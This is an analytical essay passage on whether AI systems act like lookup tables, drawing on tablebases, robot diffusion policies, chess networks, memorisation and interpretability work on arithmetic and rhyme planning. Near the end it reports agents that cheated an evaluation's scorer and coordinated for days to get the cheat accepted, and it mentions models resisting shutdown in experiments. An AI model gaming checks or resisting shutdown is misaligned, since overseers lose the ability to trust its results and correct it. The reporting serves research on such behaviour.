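In February 2026 the chess site Lichess announced a table for some positions with eight pieces. The table, described in Lichess' *Op1*, covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so the builders could compute these positions without computing all the others. The table has about $5 \times 10^{14}$ positions and takes up 63 tebibytes (69 terabytes), which its builders sent across the Atlantic on three hard drives. It covers only 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece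 positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that come up in real games. A complete eight-piece table would need about 90 times as many positions as the seven-piece one, and Lichess does not expect one soon.

On the positions they cover, the tables beat both human analysis and ordinary search. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that only one of Black's moves saved the game in a famous 1984 ending between Karpov and Kasparov, and the new table confirms it with a lookup. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes another position in which a strong engine, given a minute on a modern laptop, finds Black's best move but rates Black as only slightly better, while the table shows that Black is winning. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions a win that takes 584 moves.

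### How a tablebase differs from the imagined table

A tablebase is indexed by the position on the board, whereas a lookup-table agent is indexed by the whole history. A huge number of games can lead to the same position, and the right move from there is nearly always the same, so the builders can merge those histories into one entry. The same merging reduced the toy task's 14 rows to three states, and it is a large part of why the table fits on disks.

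The merging loses a little information. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and the pieces on the board don't show how many such moves have been played. The compact seven-piece tables store a distance designed to account for this rule. The eight-piece table doesn't account for it, and the 584-move win exists only if the players ignore the rule.

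The entries also store the values of positions rather than moves. To choose a move, a program playing from a tablebase uses the rules of chess to predict the position each legal move leads to, then compares the stored values of those positions to find the best outcome. This is a very simple version of Altair's three parts, with a planner that looks one move ahead. If the builders had stored the best move instead, the program would lack even this structure. In either case, all the difficult planning happened before the game.

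People would not normally say that this earlier planning involved a mind. In Block's story a programmer thought of each reply, whereas a program found the moves in a 584-move win by checking every possibility against the rules. But the program had a model of the game, a goal and an exhaustive search, so tablebases fit Garrabrant's conjecture much better than the digger wasp does.

Tablebases are also a real example of a table that a limit on description length would not exclude. A short program containing the rules of chess and the six steps above could regenerate all 18.4 terabytes, given enough time.

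A tablebase gives no answer outside its domain. The builders have computed some nine-piece positions with two pairs of opposing pawns, but a chess program has to search in nearly all positions with more than eight pieces. The tables also exclude positions in which castling is still possible. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, many entries would become wrong, and someone would have to run the whole computation again. The entries are based on perfect play, so they don't distinguish between drawing moves, even if one sets a trap that most human opponents would fall into.

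### A robot that replays its demonstrations

Training might turn a robot's neural network into something close to a lookup table, even though nobody designs it to be one. A diffusion policy controls a robot by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in steps, guided by camera images, until it has a short sequence of actions. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), this method consistently outperformed earlier methods on 15 tasks in simulation and the real world. These networks often have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations of a task.

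He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, propose that such a network finds the training image most like the current one and replays the actions that went with it. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They spaced the places evenly but left a gap in the middle of the workspace. Then they tested the policy in several ways:

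- with the cup in the 30 original places;
- with the cup between those places;
- while slowly moving the cup across the gap or out of the camera's view;
- with extra objects on the table, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the view from one camera.

A policy that had learned how grasping depends on the cup's position should blend nearby demonstrations when the cup is between them. To check, He and colleagues measured the distance $d$ between the robot's path and the closest demonstration, and the distance $D$ between that demonstration and the second closest. Their similarity score is

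$$S = 1 - \frac{d}{D}.$$

An exact replay scores 1 and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. A path 2 millimetres from one demonstration scores 0.95 if the next demonstration is 40 millimetres from the first. The diffusion policy's scores stayed close to 1 with the cup in its original places, and also with distractions in the scene. When the cup was between training places, the policy replayed one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. Given strange images, including the cat and the dog, it mostly produced the same one or two sequences. The score measures only whether the robot replays a demonstration, not whether that was the right action.

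A later workshop version by He and colleagues adds two simulated tasks with 196 demonstrations each. The average scores were 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for placing a ring on a peg, both lower than for the cup but still much closer to replaying than to blending.

### The explicit replacement

If the network works like a table, an actual table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small image network converts each moment of each demonstration into a list of numbers, called a code. The network is trained to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same moment. The table stores every code along with its place in the demonstration. When the robot runs, ALT computes a code for the current view, finds the most similar stored code and plays the actions that followed it. If the similarity is below a threshold, ALT flags the situation as unfamiliar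 and the robot switches to a safe fallback.

They compared it with the diffusion policy and with a plainer table that matches images pixel by pixel:

| Policy | Success in familiar places | Time per decision | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | about 2.65 seconds | 5.3 GB |
| ALT | 100% | about 0.009 seconds | 45.5 MB |
| Pixel-by-pixel table | 63.3% | about 0.09 seconds | not given |

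ALT is therefore nearly 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and takes less than a hundredth of the space. In seven altered scenes with the cup in a familiar place, the diffusion policy replayed the wrong demonstration in two. With a loose threshold, ALT picked the right demonstration in five scenes and reported the other two as unfamiliar. With a strict threshold and no information about the arm's position, it reported all seven as unfamiliar. So a cautious setting can make the robot stop when it could have carried on, and He and colleagues say the threshold needs careful tuning.

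ALT's success shows that retrieval is enough for this task, but the similarity scores are better evidence that the diffusion policy itself relies on retrieval. Neither system is a lookup table in the strict sense of Block's machine, because neither needs an exact match. Both have to identify which stored moment a new image resembles, and the gap between 63.3 and 100 per cent suggests that much of the skill lies in this step rather than in the stored actions.

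Agarwal, Wei and colleagues note in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) that policies trained by imitation usually receive only a few recent observations. Such a policy can't do tasks that require memory, and it can get stuck repeating a movement that keeps failing. It would fail the toy task of repeating the first observation once that observation was no longer among its inputs. A complete table keyed on the history would have a different row for each failed attempt, so it could list a different action in each.

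### Where retrieval stops working

He and colleagues' explanation is that a large network trained on little data memorises its examples. In a simple demonstration, they trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters on points from the outline of a star. With few points it reproduced only those points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. They think ALT probably won't scale well to large data sets.

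The ICLR 2026 version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares the diffusion policy with two others on the same data. A network called ACT blended demonstrations but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, which had much more prior training on other data, also blended demonstrations but performed well in unfamiliar scenes. So training on a few demonstrations doesn't always lead to memorising, even for the same task.

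The precision a task requires also seems to matter. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested a retrieval policy on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires accurate insertion. It succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. A learned flow policy, a close relative of a diffusion policy, reached 84 per cent at its best, and an ordinary network with the same architecture reached 68 per cent. Pan and colleagues allow that the lookup hypothesis may hold for simpler tasks, such as moving the can.

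This is good evidence that simple retrieval doesn't explain success on precise tasks, but weaker evidence against tables in general. The retrieval policy averaged the actions from the five closest moments rather than purely replaying stored actions, and the cup experiment shows that results depend heavily on how a system measures closeness.

### Chess without a visible search

A complete table for chess is infeasible, but a network can learn from a program that searches through future moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million online games. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take one processor about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the scores. To play,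 the system scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching through future moves.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299, and Ruoss and colleagues aren't sure why. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, which a list of memorised positions couldn't do, because only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data.

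The sizes support the same conclusion. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the scores into 128 bins, so each score takes 7 bits and all of them together take about 13 gigabytes. The network takes about 1 gigabyte at 32 bits per parameter. Compression would shrink the table, so this isn't a proof, but the network is clearly much smaller than a table of the scores it was trained on.

The network sometimes drew or lost positions it was winning easily because it kept switching between plans. Once Stockfish had found a forced checkmate, it scored the position as "100 per cent" however far away the mate was, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish help choose moves in such positions. A tablebase avoids this problem only because it stores the distance to the end of the game, which lets its moves follow a consistent plan even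 though each lookup is separate.

These results are more than two years old, and stronger networks have followed. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) trained a network that recognises fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another network on Stockfish 17 and tested it on unusual positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies the inner workings of BT4, a later Leela network that plays at grandmaster level in a single pass.

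Search still makes chess programs much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's move-choosing network was rated 2292 by itself and 2858 with a modest search. The top engines use search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists their April 2026 ratings as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the tournament's.

### Look-ahead inside the network

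Ruoss and colleagues call their system searchless, meaning that no outside program makes it examine future positions. But a network with 15 layers transforms its input 15 times, and some of those steps could still work out future moves. The number of layers limits only how long such a calculation can be.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether an earlier Leela network looks ahead when run without its usual search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

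Leela keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to interfere with one square at a time:

1. Make a small change to the board that alters Leela's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run Leela on both boards.
3. Copy the internal values for one square, at one layer, from the altered board's run into the original's.
4. Measure how much less likely Leela becomes to choose the right move.

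The square of the later move, here the rook's move to h4, mattered a great deal, though it shouldn't matter much if Leela only judged the first move by its appearance. Interfering with the later move's square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to a drop from a 50 per cent chance of the right move to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's square and the altered square, the most sensitive other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

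Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 18 per cent or worse. A simple program that read Leela's internal values could predict White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

The same kind of interference would affect a finished tablebase differently. Changing the entry for the final checkmate would not change the entry for the position three moves earlier, or the first move, because the calculation that connected them is already over. In Leela, the connection is still active while it chooses a move, which is the best reason to say that it looks ahead rather than retrieving the result of somebody else's look-ahead.

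Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose hard puzzles and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move, and those made up only 17 per cent of the set. The study also showed only that Leela represents one good line of play, not that it compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. How much it does so varies a lot with the position.

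Look-ahead can also happen without affecting the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela gets wrong, and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. An observer who saw only the wrong move might assume Leela's computation never included the right one.

Leela is a counterexample to the idea that a system without a visible search must rely on stored reactions. The network of Ruoss and colleagues may not work like Leela, though. It learned from Stockfish's scores, while Leela learned by playing against itself, and two networks of similar strength can work differently inside.

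### Small domains and general agents

Endgame tablebases depend on features of chess that most of the world lacks. The rules are exact and never change, both players see the whole board, and the current position contains nearly everything that matters about earlier moves. Even so, the builders have solved only a small part of the eight-piece positions, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

The robot study is more relevant than tablebases to the probability claim, that agent-like behaviour makes agent-like structure likely. People build tablebases on purpose, so they don't show how often training produces a table by itself. He et al. found a case where training apparently did produce one, with a large network, very few examples and one narrow task. But grasping a cup in 30 places is barely agent-like in Altair's sense, and the policy didn't adapt its movements to new positions. The study is weak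 evidence about a system that handles thousands of different tasks, because such a system would need far more stored examples and meet far more situations unlike any of them.

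## Whether language models work like lookup tables

The robot policy and the chess networks each do one kind of task, while a language model does thousands. People who call a language model a lookup table may mean that it stores whole answers and retrieves them, or only that some of its parts work like small tables, or that it reacts to its input without pursuing any goals. Evidence for one of these claims often has little bearing on the others.

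### A giant table of circuits

In a March 2026 online essay, an AI safety writer tries to explain why language models are so capable yet so mild. In 2019, the writer would have expected any system with today's abilities to be an almost uncontrollable optimiser that pursued its goals tirelessly and exploited every loophole. Current models mostly don't behave like that. They seem to behave capably without any obvious agent-like structure, a combination Altair hoped to exclude with a limit on length.

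The writer describes a language model as a giant lookup table of *circuits*, which are parts of the network's computation that each do one job. The model stores a vast number of these short procedures rather than an answer for each prompt, and it selects and runs those that suit the prompt. The procedures can overlap in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition, and one procedure's output can be another's input.

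Each procedure has to be short because a model passes through its layers only once to produce a token. GPT-3's internal vectors, for example, have 12,288 entries, and adding up 12,288 numbers takes 14 rounds if each round adds all the pairs at the same time. With about six such operations in each of its 96 layers, GPT-3 needs roughly 8,000 sequential steps for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

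That leaves little room for deliberation, so the writer expects a model to choose its circuits based on features of the problem that it can detect quickly and in parallel. This would fit what the writer has observed. Models that get stuck often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to build a more complicated strategy. When they cheat on a task or resist shutdown in an experiment, they seem to take an available opportunity without making it part of a larger plan or carefully hiding what they did.

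The most hopeful inference is that if a model is a collection of short procedures, training could align it by strengthening the good ones and weakening or deleting the bad ones, one at a time. The writer guesses, very speculatively, that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. Alignment would then depend mainly on how much computing power developers were willing to use. The writer also wonders whether the optimisation happens mostly during training, which might make training the dangerous stage.

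Many commenters accepted the description but rejected the conclusions. One asked what it would mean for a circuit to be aligned if all it does is add numbers or recall a fact. Another pointed out that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into any program. The second objection seems to me the most serious problem for the hope of removing faults circuit by circuit.

Two circuits can be harmless separately but harmful when a system runs one after the other, such as a circuit that finds passwords in a file and one that writes emails. A thousand circuits form a million ordered pairs, and a long task may chain hundreds of circuits.

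Commenters also disputed how tight the limits are. The writer had argued that a model can carry its thinking forward only through the tokens it writes, each of which holds only about ten bits. The writer compared this to a row of copies of one person, each of whom hears what the previous copy said, thinks for about a second and repeats it with one word added. But a language model also has a mechanism called attention, which lets it read the internal values it computed at earlier positions in the text, thousands of numbers per position. This channel is limited too, because a result from one layer can only feed into higher layers at later positions. After about a hundred layers, any further reasoning has to pass through a written token.

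However, a model can take many more steps in sequence by writing tokens. At 8,000 steps per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow 80 million steps. The writer admits that chains of thought make the picture worse and that they haven't worked out by how much, which is a big concession given how much current models rely on written reasoning. Their verdict is split 55 to 45 between calling language models agents and calling them "stochastic parrots".

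### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training models on text with no pattern to learn. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model that has memorised part of a sequence predicts it better than chance, so the sequence can be encoded in fewer than 704 bits using the model's predictions, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised.

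They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The total amount the models memorised rose with the size of the set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision to memorise sequences.

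Other measurements give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of models that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, and reports at least 2 bits per parameter for one of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to 4 bits, and cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. The exact figure matters little here, because even at the highest one, a model's capacity is tiny compared with the number of possible prompts.

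A model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token prompts, and recording the next token for each takes 16.6 bits. The table for two-token prompts would need 166 billion bits, nearly six times the model's capacity. It wouldn't fit even if the model used all 16 bits of every parameter for storage. A model with a trillion parameters could hold that table, but the table for three-token prompts would be thousands of times too big for it.

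So a language model is not a complete table of replies, and it can't be a full record of its training data either. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store only about one bit for every 520 tokens.

In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. One theory is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages to see whether they would reproduce the rest. With a large enough training set, the models did so about as often for passages they had never seen as for training passages. Reproducing a text is therefore weaker evidence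 of retrieval than it looks. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so this result does not cover passages that appear on thousands of web pages.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can store only about one bit for every 280 of the essay's quadrillion circuits, far too little to specify each one separately. One commenter had objected on similar grounds that the real bottleneck is fitting the circuits into the weights. If a model has anywhere near that many circuits, most must be combinations of shared parts, and training that deletes one will probably disturb others.

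### Retrieval by resemblance

A model might still work like the robot policy, which replayed the demonstration closest to what its camera showed. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes something like this, that a model succeeds at a task exactly when its training data contains similar enough tasks. If so, a task's rarity should matter more, relative to its difficulty, for predicting a model's failures than for predicting a person's. The paper's example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. Little has been written about chmess, so a model should lose more of its skill than a human player would when switching from chess.

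This is a theory about how well models generalise, and it could be true of a system with any internal structure. It also needs a way to measure similarity in advance. Without one, its defenders can explain any success by saying that something in the data must have been similar enough.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* makes a more precise comparison, using rules that predict the next token from counts of what followed similar strings in the training data. On a collection of simple stories, the best set of rules matched a model's top choice up to 79 per cent of the time, which is a lot for what is basically a table of counts. However, each prediction is matched with whichever rule turns out to fit it, so we can't predict from this result which rule will fit. The paper presents the rules as a description of the model's predictions rather than an explanation of them.

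*Against LLM Reductionism* makes a fair complaint about the word "just" in claims that models are just huge lookup tables. The comparison is partly true, but "just" suggests that models can only repeat what they have memorised, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### How models add

Arithmetic is a good place to look for that evidence, because a large model has room for a table of sums. There are 501,501 pairs of whole numbers from 0 upwards whose sum is at most 1,000. Storing all the sums takes about 5 million bits, which would occupy 1.4 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is a small fraction of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it stores such a table.

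Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They copied one component's output from a problem such as 21 + 17 into another, such as 226 − 68, and measured how much the answer changed, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions. The components that mattered accounted for 96 per cent of the model's arithmetic performance. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, were enough.

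Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such types.

Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

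To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implement one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, more than on other problems. The models still solved many of these problems because other rules favoured the right answer. Deleting an entry from a table of whole problems, by contrast, would ruin only one answer. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

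Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much tidier in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles of different sizes. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle

$$\theta_T(a) = \frac{2\pi a}{T},$$

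so it goes once round every time $a$ increases by $T$. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and the circles make a kind of helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles, as if turning the hands of a clock. For 36 + 59, measured in fractions of a turn and leaving out whole turns, this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
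| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It ends in 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are less than 4 degrees apart. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The line helps to tell 95 from 195.

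Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They ran the model on one problem, inserted internal values from a second, and measured how much this raised the score of the second problem's answer. At the best layer, the real values raised it by 8.34. A reconstruction from the line and four circles, which needs only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial reconstruction raised it by 3.09. So the model seems to use the helix for addition. For some other tasks, including whole-number division, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the same size. The models also made mistakes that an exact algorithm wouldn't. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right and Llama3.1-8B got 98 per cent.

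The two accounts are closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to even numbers could take its input from the circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range of results could take its input from the line. Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only one part of a more complicated mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds support in the literature for both heuristics and structured algorithms, and treats the question as open.

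### A table that depends on the microscope

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the network with 30 million simpler units, called features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. For 36 + 59 they found two paths. The first produces an estimate near 92. The second contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which means the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

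Lindsey and colleagues call the units that pair up the inputs "lookup table" features, and compare them to the addition table that children memorise for single digits. That table has 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would have 10,000. By Levesque's standard, a system that uses the small table and combines the results is adding.

The model also uses the same entry in different contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A list of answers to addition problems would not explain this, because the text contains no addition problem. Another part of the network has to detect that addition is needed and supply the numbers.

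When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This doesn't match what they found inside the model. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence about whether it looked something up or calculated it.

The table-like features may partly be a product of the method. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a later update from the same team, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues write that the lookup-table description of addition "misses key structure in the model". The units in the team's earlier work could only switch on for particular inputs and add something fixed to the output. Describing the rotation of a clock hand with such units would require a separate unit for each pair of positions, so the description would look like a table even though the hand simply turns.

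Their alternative uses units that transform the input they receive. On one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest version reproduced the network's output more accurately than versions of the older method that took 1,024 times as much computation to train. The work is preliminary, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim that a network contains a table if the tool used to examine it can only find tables. The toy task was ambiguous in the same way, since the 14-row table and the three-state machine describe the same behaviour.

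### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Unlike addition, writing verse might involve planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can finish a rhyming couplet. The model can improvise, writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it can choose the final word first and then choose the other words to lead up to it.

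Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse, though they had expected it to improvise. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In another test, they inserted a new target word into 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

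This is direct evidence for the commenters' point about attention. The token at that position is a line break, which carries no information about rabbits, yet later words depend on what the model computed there. Changing the features at other positions did not have this effect.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present cases where it worked.

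Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method in *What's the plan?* to test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal values at the end of first lines that rhymed with one sound, such as "-ing", and did the same for another, such as "-ight". Adding the difference between the two averages at a single position was usually enough to switch the rhyme. In one example, this changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

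Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They gave each model only the second line, with its last word removed, and had it fill the gap. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Reading the later word from the model's internal values isn't enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its later outputs are easy to predict, though it has planned nothing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes places where researchers can read the coming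 rhyme from places where changing the internal values changes the rhyme. This distinction is especially important for lookup tables, because anyone with the table and the history can predict much of what comes later.

Hanna and Ameisen used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The one with 14 billion got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Switching off its features for the planned word made it less accurate on these cases, and amplifying the same kind of features in smaller models often corrected their mistakes. In rhyming couplets, however, even the large models often identified a rhyme early but did little to prepare for it.

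Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. Maar and colleagues steer models towards a family of rhymes and look for any change in the words before the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen look for a mechanism that works back from one particular word. Both find that models represent something about the end of a line before they reach it. How much this affects the words in between is less certain and may vary between models.

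Even the clearest cases show only a small piece of agent-like structure. Claude had a target and wrote towards it, and it represented two candidates at once, but nobody showed that it predicted how each line would turn out and picked the better one. Still, a finished table has no internal target that anyone could change to redirect the rest of the line, so in this respect the model is more like the chess network Leela than like Block's machine.

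### Problems with no stored answer

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the tests involve a single word or number. The behavior of current systems over hours of work provides a different kind of evidence.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that arrangements like a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found a better one. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for 80 years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported results on ten more long-standing problems, in fields from group theory to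 lattice cryptography.

The models can't have retrieved these answers, because nobody had written them down, but it is much harder to rule out that they retrieved the parts. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* notes that the tools for the Erdős problem came from algebraic number theory, an established field fairly distant from the geometry of points in a plane. The solution combined existing tools in a new way. Human mathematicians often do the same, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are lookup tables.

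The proofs are therefore compatible with a giant table of circuits, as long as the circuits can combine into long, original arguments. They are harder to reconcile with *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*. Its defenders could say that the training data contained similar enough proofs, but if that explanation extends to a problem that experts failed to solve for 80 years, the theory no longer predicts many failures.

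Long computations can also span many passes through a network. Scientific American reports that, for one successful proof, OpenAI prompted the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents running in parallel. Such agents can check and build on each other's results, which a single lookup can't do. McDermott's point about ordinary processors applies here too, since a long series of small lookups can still run a planner.

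None of this shows that a model has goals of its own, since people chose the problems and asked for the proofs. Evidence about goals has to come from what systems do when their instructions don't specify what to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had found a general way to cheat, and that they then coordinated for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

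That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models misbehave only by taking whatever opportunity is in front of them. The agents could have kept the effort going through what they passed on to one another, so it doesn't show that any single agent had a lasting goal. But the March 2026 essay expressed the hope that developers could make a model safe by checking its circuits one at a time, and such a check could easily miss a plan that exists only in the way many agents work together.
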